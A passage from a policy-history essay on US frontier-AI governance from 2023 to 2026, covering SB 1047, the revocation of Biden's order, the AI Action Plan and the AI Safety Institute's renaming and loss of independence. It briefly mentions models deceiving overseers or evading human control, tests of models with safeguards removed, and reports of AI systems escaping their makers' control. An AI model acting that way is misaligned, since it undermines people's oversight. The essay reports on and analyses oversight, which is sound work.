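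The weakest area was the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results, apparently because they counted Palantir, a data-analysis company, as zero in one and 100% in the other. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero.

A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies may also have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their most valuable files. A high score does not show that signing changed a company's behavior, because the company might have done the same things anyway. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises than that companies had broken them. Amodei had similarly noted in his letter that nothing stopped companies from making misleading statements about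 their safety protocols or test results.

### The departures from OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's safety staff, who could see more than outsiders, lost confidence in the company. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. They had jointly led a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to products.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, also left that year. He told CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without the required approval. In June he was one of more than a dozen current and former OpenAI and Google staff who asked for better whistleblower protection. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to raise concerns, and it dropped terms that had barred departing staff from criticising it.

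Kokotajlo supported SB 1047 because he did not think a company under pressure could be trusted to follow its own procedures. In August two former OpenAI researchers criticised the company's opposition to the bill in a letter, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). Their careers had depended on OpenAI, so their views are hard to attribute to self-interest. The departures show that the company no longer represented the views of some of its best-informed experts, though not that everyone who worked on safety there agreed with those who left.

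### Investors and Republicans

Venture investors had never been part of the coalition and were closer to what Sabatier would call a rival one, with its own beliefs about what AI policy was for. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener that SB 1047 would burden start-ups, favour large companies with "armies of lawyers" and help China catch up. The firm wanted government to punish harmful uses of AI, many of which were already crimes, instead of regulating developers.

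The firm's evidence about start-ups was weaker. To show how quickly the bill's reach would grow, the firm listed three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but they came from Google, Meta and probably OpenAI. The bill also applied that figure only to the extra computation used to fine-tune (further train) a model already above the main threshold.

The letter was about California, but much of its reasoning also applied to Executive Order 14110, which likewise placed duties on developers and used a computing threshold. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, endorsed Trump in July 2024, and AI policy was among their complaints about Biden. Fortune (2024) reported that the views of Trump's running mate, JD Vance, reflected his ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit AI regulation. Investors' influence on the Republican position is less clear, because Trump had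 taken it well before those endorsements. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed the order, he promised to cancel it on "Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024).

The Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform on 8 July, calling the order "dangerous" and saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The platform did not mention pre-deployment testing or AISI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a more procedural objection. He argued in *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". Republicans could thus oppose the order without taking a position on whether frontier models were dangerous.

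### How much of the split came first?

The dispute over SB 1047 can be read as an ordinary disagreement between partners who agreed about the danger but not about who should be liable if something went wrong. Amodei thought much of the disagreement came from a real dilemma in which the risks were growing fast enough to need regulation soon, but the methods for reducing them were changing too fast to write into law.

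Cooperation on testing continued despite the dispute over SB 1047. NIST announced AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August, the day the California Senate gave the bill final approval. Both companies submitted models for testing that autumn, and industry groups asked Congress to preserve AISI. OpenAI had also praised an executive order requiring developers to report to the government, so it did not oppose every binding rule.

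Most large developers resisted a law that could make them liable for harm or stop a release. They had split from the independent safety groups over this at least five months before Trump took office, so the change of government cannot have caused the split. The federal side of the coalition was still intact. Republicans had promised to dismantle part of it, but no developer had yet had to choose between defending the Biden scheme and pleasing a president who wanted to end it.

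## What did the 2025 orders and the AI Action Plan remove, and what did they keep?

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the federal government's only binding requirement that frontier developers report on their models. Much of the rest of Biden's AI policy lasted longer, because some of the work was already finished, Congress had required some of it, and the new administration wanted some for its own reasons. In July 2025 the White House still planned to test whether American models could help people build weapons or mount cyberattacks.

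### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda he cancelled, including others on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, he criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but gives no reason for revoking the AI order.

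An executive order is mainly a president's instruction to federal agencies. Cancelling it leaves in place any regulations they have already issued and any reports they have already published. Trump therefore also told two of his policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. He gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. One of these memoranda, from 2024, dealt with AI.

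The reporting duty on developers was the clearest immediate loss. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) had proposed a permanent version. According to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions. The bureau based the proposal mainly on Biden's order and the Defense Production Act. The Act remained law, so Commerce may still have had the power to ask for reports, but the president no longer directed it to. Biden had set the threshold above most models then on sale, so the duty probably ended before it covered many models.

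Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, prematurely treated the federal infrastructure for testing frontier models as also lost. Trump had not abolished AISI, and his order did not mention its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were separate documents.

Many of Biden's instructions were also one-off tasks, and revoking the order did not undo the work already finished. The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) notes that, according to the Biden administration, agencies had met all their goals under the order by the end of 2024, apart from a few with 2025 deadlines. The finished work included a Commerce agency's 2024 report on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify), though Trump could ignore it.

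Wiley also pointed out that Trump had left in place two of Biden's last AI-related orders, one on data centres and one on cybersecurity. Frazier thought Trump might have kept the data-centre order because he wanted the industry to grow.

For several days it was unclear what would happen to rules that agencies had based partly on the revoked order. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* gave two examples, a rule on health software and a Commerce Department rule on worldwide access to advanced AI chips. Trump later withdrew the chip rule, but that took a separate decision.

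### Executive Order 14179

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He presented this goal as good for the economy, for the country's security and for human flourishing. To determine what else agencies should remove, his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security had to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with this policy or might hinder it.

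Agency heads had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions the advisers identified, or propose to do so. If that would take time, they had to in the meantime grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed. They could do this only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", which protected anything Congress had required.

Trump's standard was loose enough that officials could use it to argue for or against pre-deployment testing. They could oppose testing as an obstacle to dominance if they thought it slowed companies down, or defend it as a contribution to national security if they thought it kept weapons knowledge from terrorists. The order does not mention AISI, frontier models or testing, but officials who wanted to keep a Biden programme now had to show that it would not get in the way of American dominance.

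Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its rules on the government's own use of AI and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President Vance gave the fullest early account of the new policy on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. The summit followed earlier ones in Britain and Seoul, and was the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance said his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which had been the theme of the British summit.

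His four main points were that American AI should remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers. He said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety."

Vance also said that the people demanding regulation most aggressively were very often those who already had an advantage in the market, and that officials should ask whether a proposed safety rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is close to Yandle's argument about bootleggers, except that Vance used it as a reason to distrust the partnership between developers and government. His claim fits Altman's 2023 request for licences fairly well, but it fits 2024 badly, when several of the largest developers opposed a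 binding safety law in California that exempted most of their smaller rivals.

Near the end Vance said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window". The dangers he described in most detail came from hostile governments. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to keep adversaries from gaining capabilities that could threaten the public. He did not mention the risk that the models themselves might be dangerous, for example by deceiving the people overseeing them. Biden's officials had worried about that risk as well as about adversaries.

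The speech to foreign leaders was a fairly good guide to what followed, although it changed no American rules itself. Five months later, the White House quoted it in the introduction to its action plan.

### Rules for the government's own AI

On 3 April, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, replaced Biden's two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The new versions differ from the old ones much less than a White House fact sheet suggested. The fact sheet, quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, described them as a fundamental shift in "perspectives and direction".

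*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) still required most agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly list of their uses of AI. It also required them to test "high-impact" AI before using it and assess its likely effects, including on privacy and civil rights. AI counted as high-impact if its output was a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. If an agency could not meet the minimum standards for such a system, it had to stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

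Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) judged the continuity between the old and new rules "more striking than the change". Vought merged the Biden budget office's separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. He also took two items off the list of sensitive uses, election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent. Agencies got until April 2026 to comply, whereas Biden's deadline had been December 2024. But the new purchasing rules were stricter in one respect, barring suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent.

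The tone changed more than the duties. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that chief AI officers kept their posts but were now told to act as "change agents and AI advocates" and to remove barriers to innovation.

These rules survived partly because they had a different legal basis from the reporting duty. Vought wrote that the AI in Government Act of 2020 required him to issue the memorandum, and another statute required the yearly lists. Trump could change the rules' contents but could not simply drop them. He also had a reason to keep them, since he had set out principles for trustworthy government AI in an order during his first term.

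"Pre-deployment testing" in the memorandum means something different from the testing AISI did. Under the memorandum, a federal hospital might test whether a diagnostic tool works on its own patients. AISI tested whether a general-purpose model could help someone break into a computer network, whoever the user might be. An administration could easily keep the hospital's testing rule and lose interest in AISI's work. The memorandum also excluded national security systems, as Biden's had, according to Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025).

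### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. Hujber reports that it identifies over 90 federal actions, many of which, such as quicker permits for data centres and training for electricians, are far from the concerns of safety researchers. These recommendations to agencies created no new law and placed no direct duty on developers.

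In Executive Order 14179, Trump called the revoked policies barriers to American AI innovation. The full text of the plan, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), adds the more specific objection that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This objection to possible future regulation had some basis, since Biden's administration had described the voluntary commitments as a first step towards binding obligations.

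The plan also mentions the Defense Production Act, but only as one of several ways to pay for new manufacturing technology. Biden had used the act to obtain information from developers.

### State laws

Supporters of binding rules had been looking to the states because no federal statute was expected soon. The White House now recommended that agencies with AI-related funding consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where a state's rules might make it less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's work.

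A state could keep its law and lose the federal funding, so this was not preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The plan also says that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. It does not explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one, so a state considering a bill like SB 1047 could not know in advance whether it would risk its funding.

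Congress had just removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's main budget bill. In CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a set of comments by researchers at the Washington security think tank, Vivek Chilukuri saw the funding provision as a second attempt at the same policy. He thought the new threat's deterrent effect on states would depend on how broadly officials read "AI-related", and he expected the money at stake to grow. Trump issued a separate order on state AI laws that December.

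### What the plan kept from safety research

The AI Action Plan's passages on research would have been familiar to anyone who had worked with AISI. The White House acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often could not explain why a model had produced a particular output. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Control researchers try to keep an AI system within set limits even if it tries to get round them, and robustness researchers try to make models behave properly when given inputs designed to fool them.

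Safety researchers had long worked on these problems because they feared what powerful models might do. The White House gave a more practical reason, that armed forces cannot make full use of a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. The difference may not matter much to the research itself, since a method for detecting deception would be useful for both purposes. But it could affect funding, because a defence agency might stop paying once a system was predictable enough for its own missions.

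On evaluation, the White House asked NIST to publish guidance to help federal agencies test AI for their own work. It also recommended secure facilities for testing new systems, meetings at least twice a year between agencies and researchers, and continued use of NIST's consortium of outside experts. It said regulators should "over time" explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. That left a little room for compulsory testing in industries that already had regulators, but the White House proposed no new law for frontier models.

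The AI Action Plan comes closest to AISI's original work near the end, in the pillar on diplomacy and security. It warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The White House argued that American companies were ahead, so any dangers in their models would probably soon appear in adversaries' models too. AISI, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to lead evaluations of these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The White House also wanted federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, as Elizabeth Kelly had in 2024.

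The plan's list of national security risks includes weapons and cyberattacks, as Biden's order did, but omits the order's other example, evading human control through deception. DARPA's research on control might address that risk indirectly, but the plan does not assign testing for it to CAISI. The plan also gives CAISI two new tasks, looking for hidden back doors in adversaries' systems and studying whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

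The White House went further on biosecurity than Biden had. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus might order the DNA from a commercial supplier, so both administrations wanted suppliers to check their customers' orders. Biden's order had told agencies to make such screening a condition of funding for life-science research, and suggested a supplier's own attestation could be enough. The 2025 plan applies the condition to all institutions that receive federal money for scientific research, and calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Although the administration generally disliked regulation, it recommended a binding rule against a catastrophic risk, one that would apply to laboratories and DNA suppliers rather than AI developers.

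The White House was much less willing to keep the parts of Biden's agenda that dealt with social harms. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. It also wanted the government to buy language models only from developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Caleb Withers of CNAS pointed out that this standard would be hard to apply, because a model's apparent political leaning can come from its training data without anyone having chosen it, and people can disagree about what counts as ideological bias.

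### How companies and safety groups responded

The day after publishing the AI Action Plan, the White House released *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a long collection of endorsements. It contains only praise, so it can't show how common praise was. Many of the supporters had little to do with frontier models, including trade groups for soft drinks, estate agents and coal mining. But the collection also includes Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Palantir and the chief executive of Nvidia, and all six companies had signed Biden's voluntary commitments two years earlier.

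Companies and trade groups welcomed the plan for different reasons. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, welcomed the "right regulatory environment" for investment and said that Trump's leadership would help the industry "keep our foot on the gas". IBM's chief executive also praised the plan's approach to regulation. Neither mentioned testing, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the roles given to CAISI and NIST. NetChoice, another trade group, called the difference between Trump's and Biden's administrations "effectively night and day".

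Anthropic was encouraged by the plans for infrastructure and for "strengthening safety testing and security coordination", and said many of the recommendations matched its own advice to the White House. It also asked for "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and strong export controls. The White House printed only extracts from the statement, so the collection may leave out any reservations the company had.

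Some advocates of stronger AI safeguards also liked much of the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* said many of the provisions belonged to an emerging "bipartisan consensus", and that parts of the plan would increase oversight and reduce risk. The group highlighted the research on interpretability, control and robustness. It objected to withholding money from states and to the requirement for "objective" language models, which it thought could turn AI policy into a partisan fight.

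Developers and safety advocates could both welcome the plan because it recommended research and testing without requiring anything of developers. Their approval is weak evidence that they still agreed about regulation, since the plan did not make either group give anything up.

### How far was it a reversal?

The table below lists the main provisions of Biden's order, and of the programmes that grew out of it, with their status by the end of 2025. Entries based on the Action Plan show what the administration said it wanted, but agencies may have done less.

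| Provision | Fate | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on large models, security and test results, and reports on large computing clusters | Ended | Trump revoked the instruction behind them |
| Federal testing of frontier models through AISI | Renamed and narrowed | CAISI was to concentrate on national security, with no mention of testing for loss of human control |
| NIST guidance on AI risks and testing | Narrowed | The plan removed social topics from NIST's framework and emphasised help for federal agencies |
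| Study of open-weight models | Completed in 2024 | The plan gave open models stronger support |
| Screening of DNA orders | Continued | The plan recommended wider coverage and real enforcement |
| Rules on agencies' use and purchase of AI | Continued | Vought simplified the categories and extended the deadline |
| Chief AI officers | Continued | Their role shifted towards promoting AI |
| Pilot programme giving researchers access to computing power | Continued | The plan proposed making it a lasting operation |
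| Measures against bias and discrimination | Narrowed | Civil-rights safeguards remained for agencies' own AI, but the wider agenda went |

The administration ended one of the nine items in the table outright, and on DNA screening it wanted to go further than Biden, so "reversal" describes most of them poorly. Several of the programmes that continued already had support before Biden's order. Chilukuri traces the computing programme, for instance, to a bipartisan bill from 2020.

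The relationship between government and developers changed under Trump. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require information from companies, and had presented their voluntary commitments as a step toward law. Trump removed the requirement and treated the prospect of further regulation as a threat to American leadership. This changed what Sabatier calls policy core beliefs, which include how much to leave to the market. The Trump administration kept another policy core belief, that government should check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

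The reporting duty was narrow, and the permanent rule was still a proposal in September 2024, so it is easy to exaggerate what the public lost in practice. But the duty covered developers whether or not they wanted to cooperate, which voluntary testing could not do. After January 2025, Biden's order no longer required a company to tell the government if its own tests showed that a new model gave substantial help with a biological weapon.

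## What became of the AI Safety Institute?

AISI outlasted Executive Order 14110. By November 2026 it had been renamed twice and had testing agreements with more developers than in 2024. But it had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its findings, and White House officials were taking over its supervision. Its name, mandate, staff, access to models and independence changed at different times.

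### The appeal to Congress

In late 2024 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked Congress to preserve AISI by establishing it in law. Otherwise, a new president could close the institute or change its work without consulting Congress. The appeal suggests that the companies valued federal testing, but they gave up little by making it, since AISI had no power over them. Google and Meta joined even though neither was part of the testing agreements announced that August.

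Congress did not act before Trump took office. Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's director, left in February 2025. The administration was then planning to dismiss recently hired staff across NIST, which particularly threatened AISI because it was little more than a year old. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that AISI had been bracing for changes since the inauguration and was left out of the Paris summit where Vance spoke.

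NIST's own leadership was also unsettled. *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), a set of slides for a June meeting of the agency's advisers, lists seven officials under leadership changes, six of them in acting roles. Craig Burkhardt was himself NIST's acting director.

### Lutnick's new mandate

Axios reported on 29 May 2025 that the administration planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One Axios source said an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same duties as before. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which omits the word "safety".

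In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick presented the change as lifting restrictions. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." This described AISI poorly, since the institute had issued only voluntary guidance, although Kelly had acknowledged that such guidance could still influence companies.

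The detailed mandate was closer to AISI's earlier work than Lutnick's remarks suggested:

| Subject | AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Its first published test covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Models | The most advanced models; both joint tests with Britain were of American ones | American and adversary systems, including a search for back doors and foreign influence |
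| Standards | Voluntary guidance, with comments from companies, universities and civil society | Voluntary guidance and standards, with help for industry in developing them |
| Work abroad | Joint testing with the British institute | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation and seeking American dominance of AI standards |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The word "demonstrable" probably narrowed the mandate most. A hacking exercise can demonstrate a cyber risk, but it is harder to demonstrate that a future model might deceive its overseers or escape their control. Lutnick listed risks only as examples, so he did not forbid CAISI to study loss of control, but he did not instruct staff to study it either. The omission looked more serious by September 2026, when reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control led Trump to ask companies for a voluntary safety pact.

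CAISI also had to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government. AISI had worked closely with companies too, but its founding announcement had promised a role for universities and civil society, and Lutnick's statement mentions neither. This arrangement is convenient for developers that would otherwise deal with several agencies, but it also makes CAISI something of an advocate for the companies whose products it tests, especially since it was supposed to defend American technology against foreign regulators. Its officials might hesitate to publish a finding that a foreign regulator could use against an American company.

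Some safety advocates were relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties and industry. Lutnick's remarks at an awards ceremony a week earlier, on 27 May, support this view. He said "you want a place to go" to ask whether someone had checked a model, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which took the quotation from Deadline. He evidently objected more to the institute's reputation than to testing.

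### More companies, and tests of Chinese models

The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the change of name. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added three more developers, not including Meta. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

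The new agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may also give CAISI versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testing these versions can show what an attacker could get from a model by bypassing its safeguards, such as instructions for making a weapon that the model would otherwise refuse to give.

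Only two developers signed agreements while Kelly was director, and the number rose to five under Trump. Judged only by its access to unreleased models, the institute was stronger in May 2026 than it ever was under Biden.

Its best-known public work under the new name was on Chinese models. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the developer DeepSeek that reported shortcomings and security risks. It published another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised this work in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), writing that it showed how Chinese models compared with American ones and helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

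The DeepSeek evaluations were useful because anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and build them into a product. But they are weak evidence of CAISI's independence, since the administration had good reason to welcome bad news about a Chinese competitor. AISI's 2024 report on Claude is better evidence of independence in the earlier period. The testers depended on Anthropic's goodwill for access, yet they still published that Claude's safeguards were easy to defeat.

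### Two directors in one spring

CAISI's leadership became unstable just as its access was growing. In April 2026 the administration hired a director, Collin Burns, and removed him within days. Zhang's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, cites a Washington Post report that officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration.

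That explanation comes from unnamed sources. If it is right, a director can lose the post over a job at the wrong company, and the administration is choosing testers partly by its current relations with the companies they test. Other specialists may then hesitate to apply. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a company that builds one. AISI had relied on such people, including Paul Christiano.

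Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. When CAISI announced the new agreements in May, he said that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential" to understanding frontier AI. He resigned after about three months, and officials confirmed his departure on 20 July, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

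Fall resigned six weeks after news broke that his agency had to stop publishing, but Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found that nobody had given a reason for his departure. Mullick (2026), in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*, reported that Arvind Raman would take over. In November the head of NIST was still also serving as acting director.

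Fall may never have had full control of CAISI. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage it jointly: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this account to a senior Commerce official who spoke to The Information, a news site. If it is accurate, the two began to share control of CAISI at about the time Fall arrived.

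### The end of public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. According to Budd, it told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Lutnick's statement had put CAISI in charge of only unclassified evaluations, so this work went to other agencies.

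A week later The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

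There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. The administration worried that new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A detailed account of a model's abilities might help an attacker decide how to use it. The NSA also knows more about cyberattacks than NIST does. The British institute had already kept its biology findings on Claude private in 2024.

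Officials can withhold dangerous details and still publish a report. AISI's 2024 reports gave enough detail for readers to judge the results. Without a report, outsiders cannot check whether a test was any good or whether officials have described its results fairly.

Budd made a similar argument on 26 June, in his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential but wanted the agency to work alongside CAISI. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because its findings helped researchers and companies outside government to understand frontier models. Budd only copied in Lutnick, whose department contained CAISI. His choice of recipients fits the later report that the two White House officials were helping to run it.

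OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the Journal's story. This matched its preference for federal oversight in the dispute over SB 1047, and is some evidence that its support for federal testing was more than a courtesy to Biden. But CAISI still could not stop the company from releasing a model.

As of 22 June, a draft text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require Commerce to establish a testing centre within NIST under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Such a law would give the centre the legal basis that the companies had asked for in 2024, so a future secretary could not simply close it. Preventing the White House from supervising the staff or withholding their reports would take further provisions, such as a duty to publish or a fixed term for the director.

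Meanwhile, other parts of the government made important decisions about frontier models with little visible help from CAISI. Zhang writes that CAISI played no central part in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In July the White House set up Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. CNBC noted that the announcement listed Commerce and several other agencies but did not mention CAISI.

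### CAISSI

By 12 October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the change of name does not mean a change of subject. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with nearly the same words as Lutnick's in 2025, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems".

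The change in supervision mattered much more. Reuters reported on 12 October, again citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

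On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who requested anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. The AP did not report whether the three officials had moved.

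The Associated Press also found that CAISSI still had no permanent director, had lost staff and was no longer publishing its research. The pause that began in June was supposed to last while agencies carried out Trump's order, but it had gone on for five months, and members of Congress had been asking about it since August. CAISSI had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, to test models from five American developers, study foreign models and help write standards.

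### A safer name or less independence?

The case that AISI's function survived is strongest for the period up to May 2026. In the first months of 2025, closure seemed possible. Dropping "safety" from the name let the administration claim a break with Biden while keeping the testers, and Lutnick's mandate justified their work on grounds Republicans could support, such as competition with China. CAISI then reached agreements with three more developers and published evaluations of foreign models, but it worked on a narrower list of risks and gave people outside industry a smaller role.

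After June 2026 the evidence points more to a loss of independence. A testing body is independent to the extent that its staff can reach conclusions that officials or companies dislike and make them known. AISI was never fully independent, since it belonged to a government department and needed developers' permission to see their models. But it had its own director, worked inside a measurement agency, and published its work. By November CAISSI had only an acting director and published nothing, and its officials were being drawn towards the White House.

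Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Burns's removal suggests that political interference could also hurt companies. If officials can dismiss a director because he once worked at Anthropic, Anthropic has some reason to wonder whether a harsh finding about its models reflects the tests or the dispute. A competitor on better terms with the White House might benefit from a gentler finding. Publishing the methods and results would protect all the companies from that suspicion, which may be one reason developers should want it.

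The Associated Press reports that some people think the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money by bringing it closer to Trump. AISI's greater independence had not given it much influence over releases. When the government forced a company to withdraw two models in June 2026, CAISI was not at the centre of the decision. Officials who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross may have a better chance of being heard in the next such decision.

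That argument works only if the White House wants accurate findings even when they are inconvenient, and the public would have little way to tell whether it does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration shows that a government agency can have both influence and openness. It runs crash tests on cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI cannot set binding standards, and since June it has not published its data either.

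The expertise is less certain to have survived. The testers kept working after the June order, and five developers had agreed to send them models. But the institute lost Kelly in 2025 and Burns and Fall in 2026, along with other staff. It had trouble keeping a director even as demand for testing grew. Secrecy could make recruitment harder still, because researchers build their reputations largely by publishing.

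The timing also fits Haas's observation that technical cooperation between governments tended to decline as its subject became prominent. CAISI had the most freedom while the White House paid it little attention. Once models such as Mythos made testing urgent for national security, senior officials became more interested in who ran the tests and who saw the results.

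## How did the developers' lobbying change?

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to create an agency that could license AI models. By March 2025 OpenAI was offering the government voluntary access to its models in return for protection from state laws. Google and Meta also complained about state laws, while Anthropic raised the possibility of compulsory testing. In June 2026 OpenAI partly returned to its 2023 position by asking for compulsory federal tests, though without any government power to stop a release. By then AI companies, executives and investors were spending heavily on both sides of the regulation debate in the 2026 elections.

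### The submissions of March 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what it should put in the AI Action Plan. Thousands of companies, groups and individuals replied, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. The large developers' replies are easy to compare because they all answered the same question within a few weeks of one another. But the developers were writing for officials they wanted to please. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, and both OpenAI and Google quoted Vance's Paris speech approvingly.

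| Company | Federal testing | State laws | Liability | Copyright | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary, through a single federal contact point | Override rules on frontier model security for companies that take part | Protection for companies that take part | Treat training on copyrighted work as fair use | Keep Biden's chip rule but let more countries buy freely |
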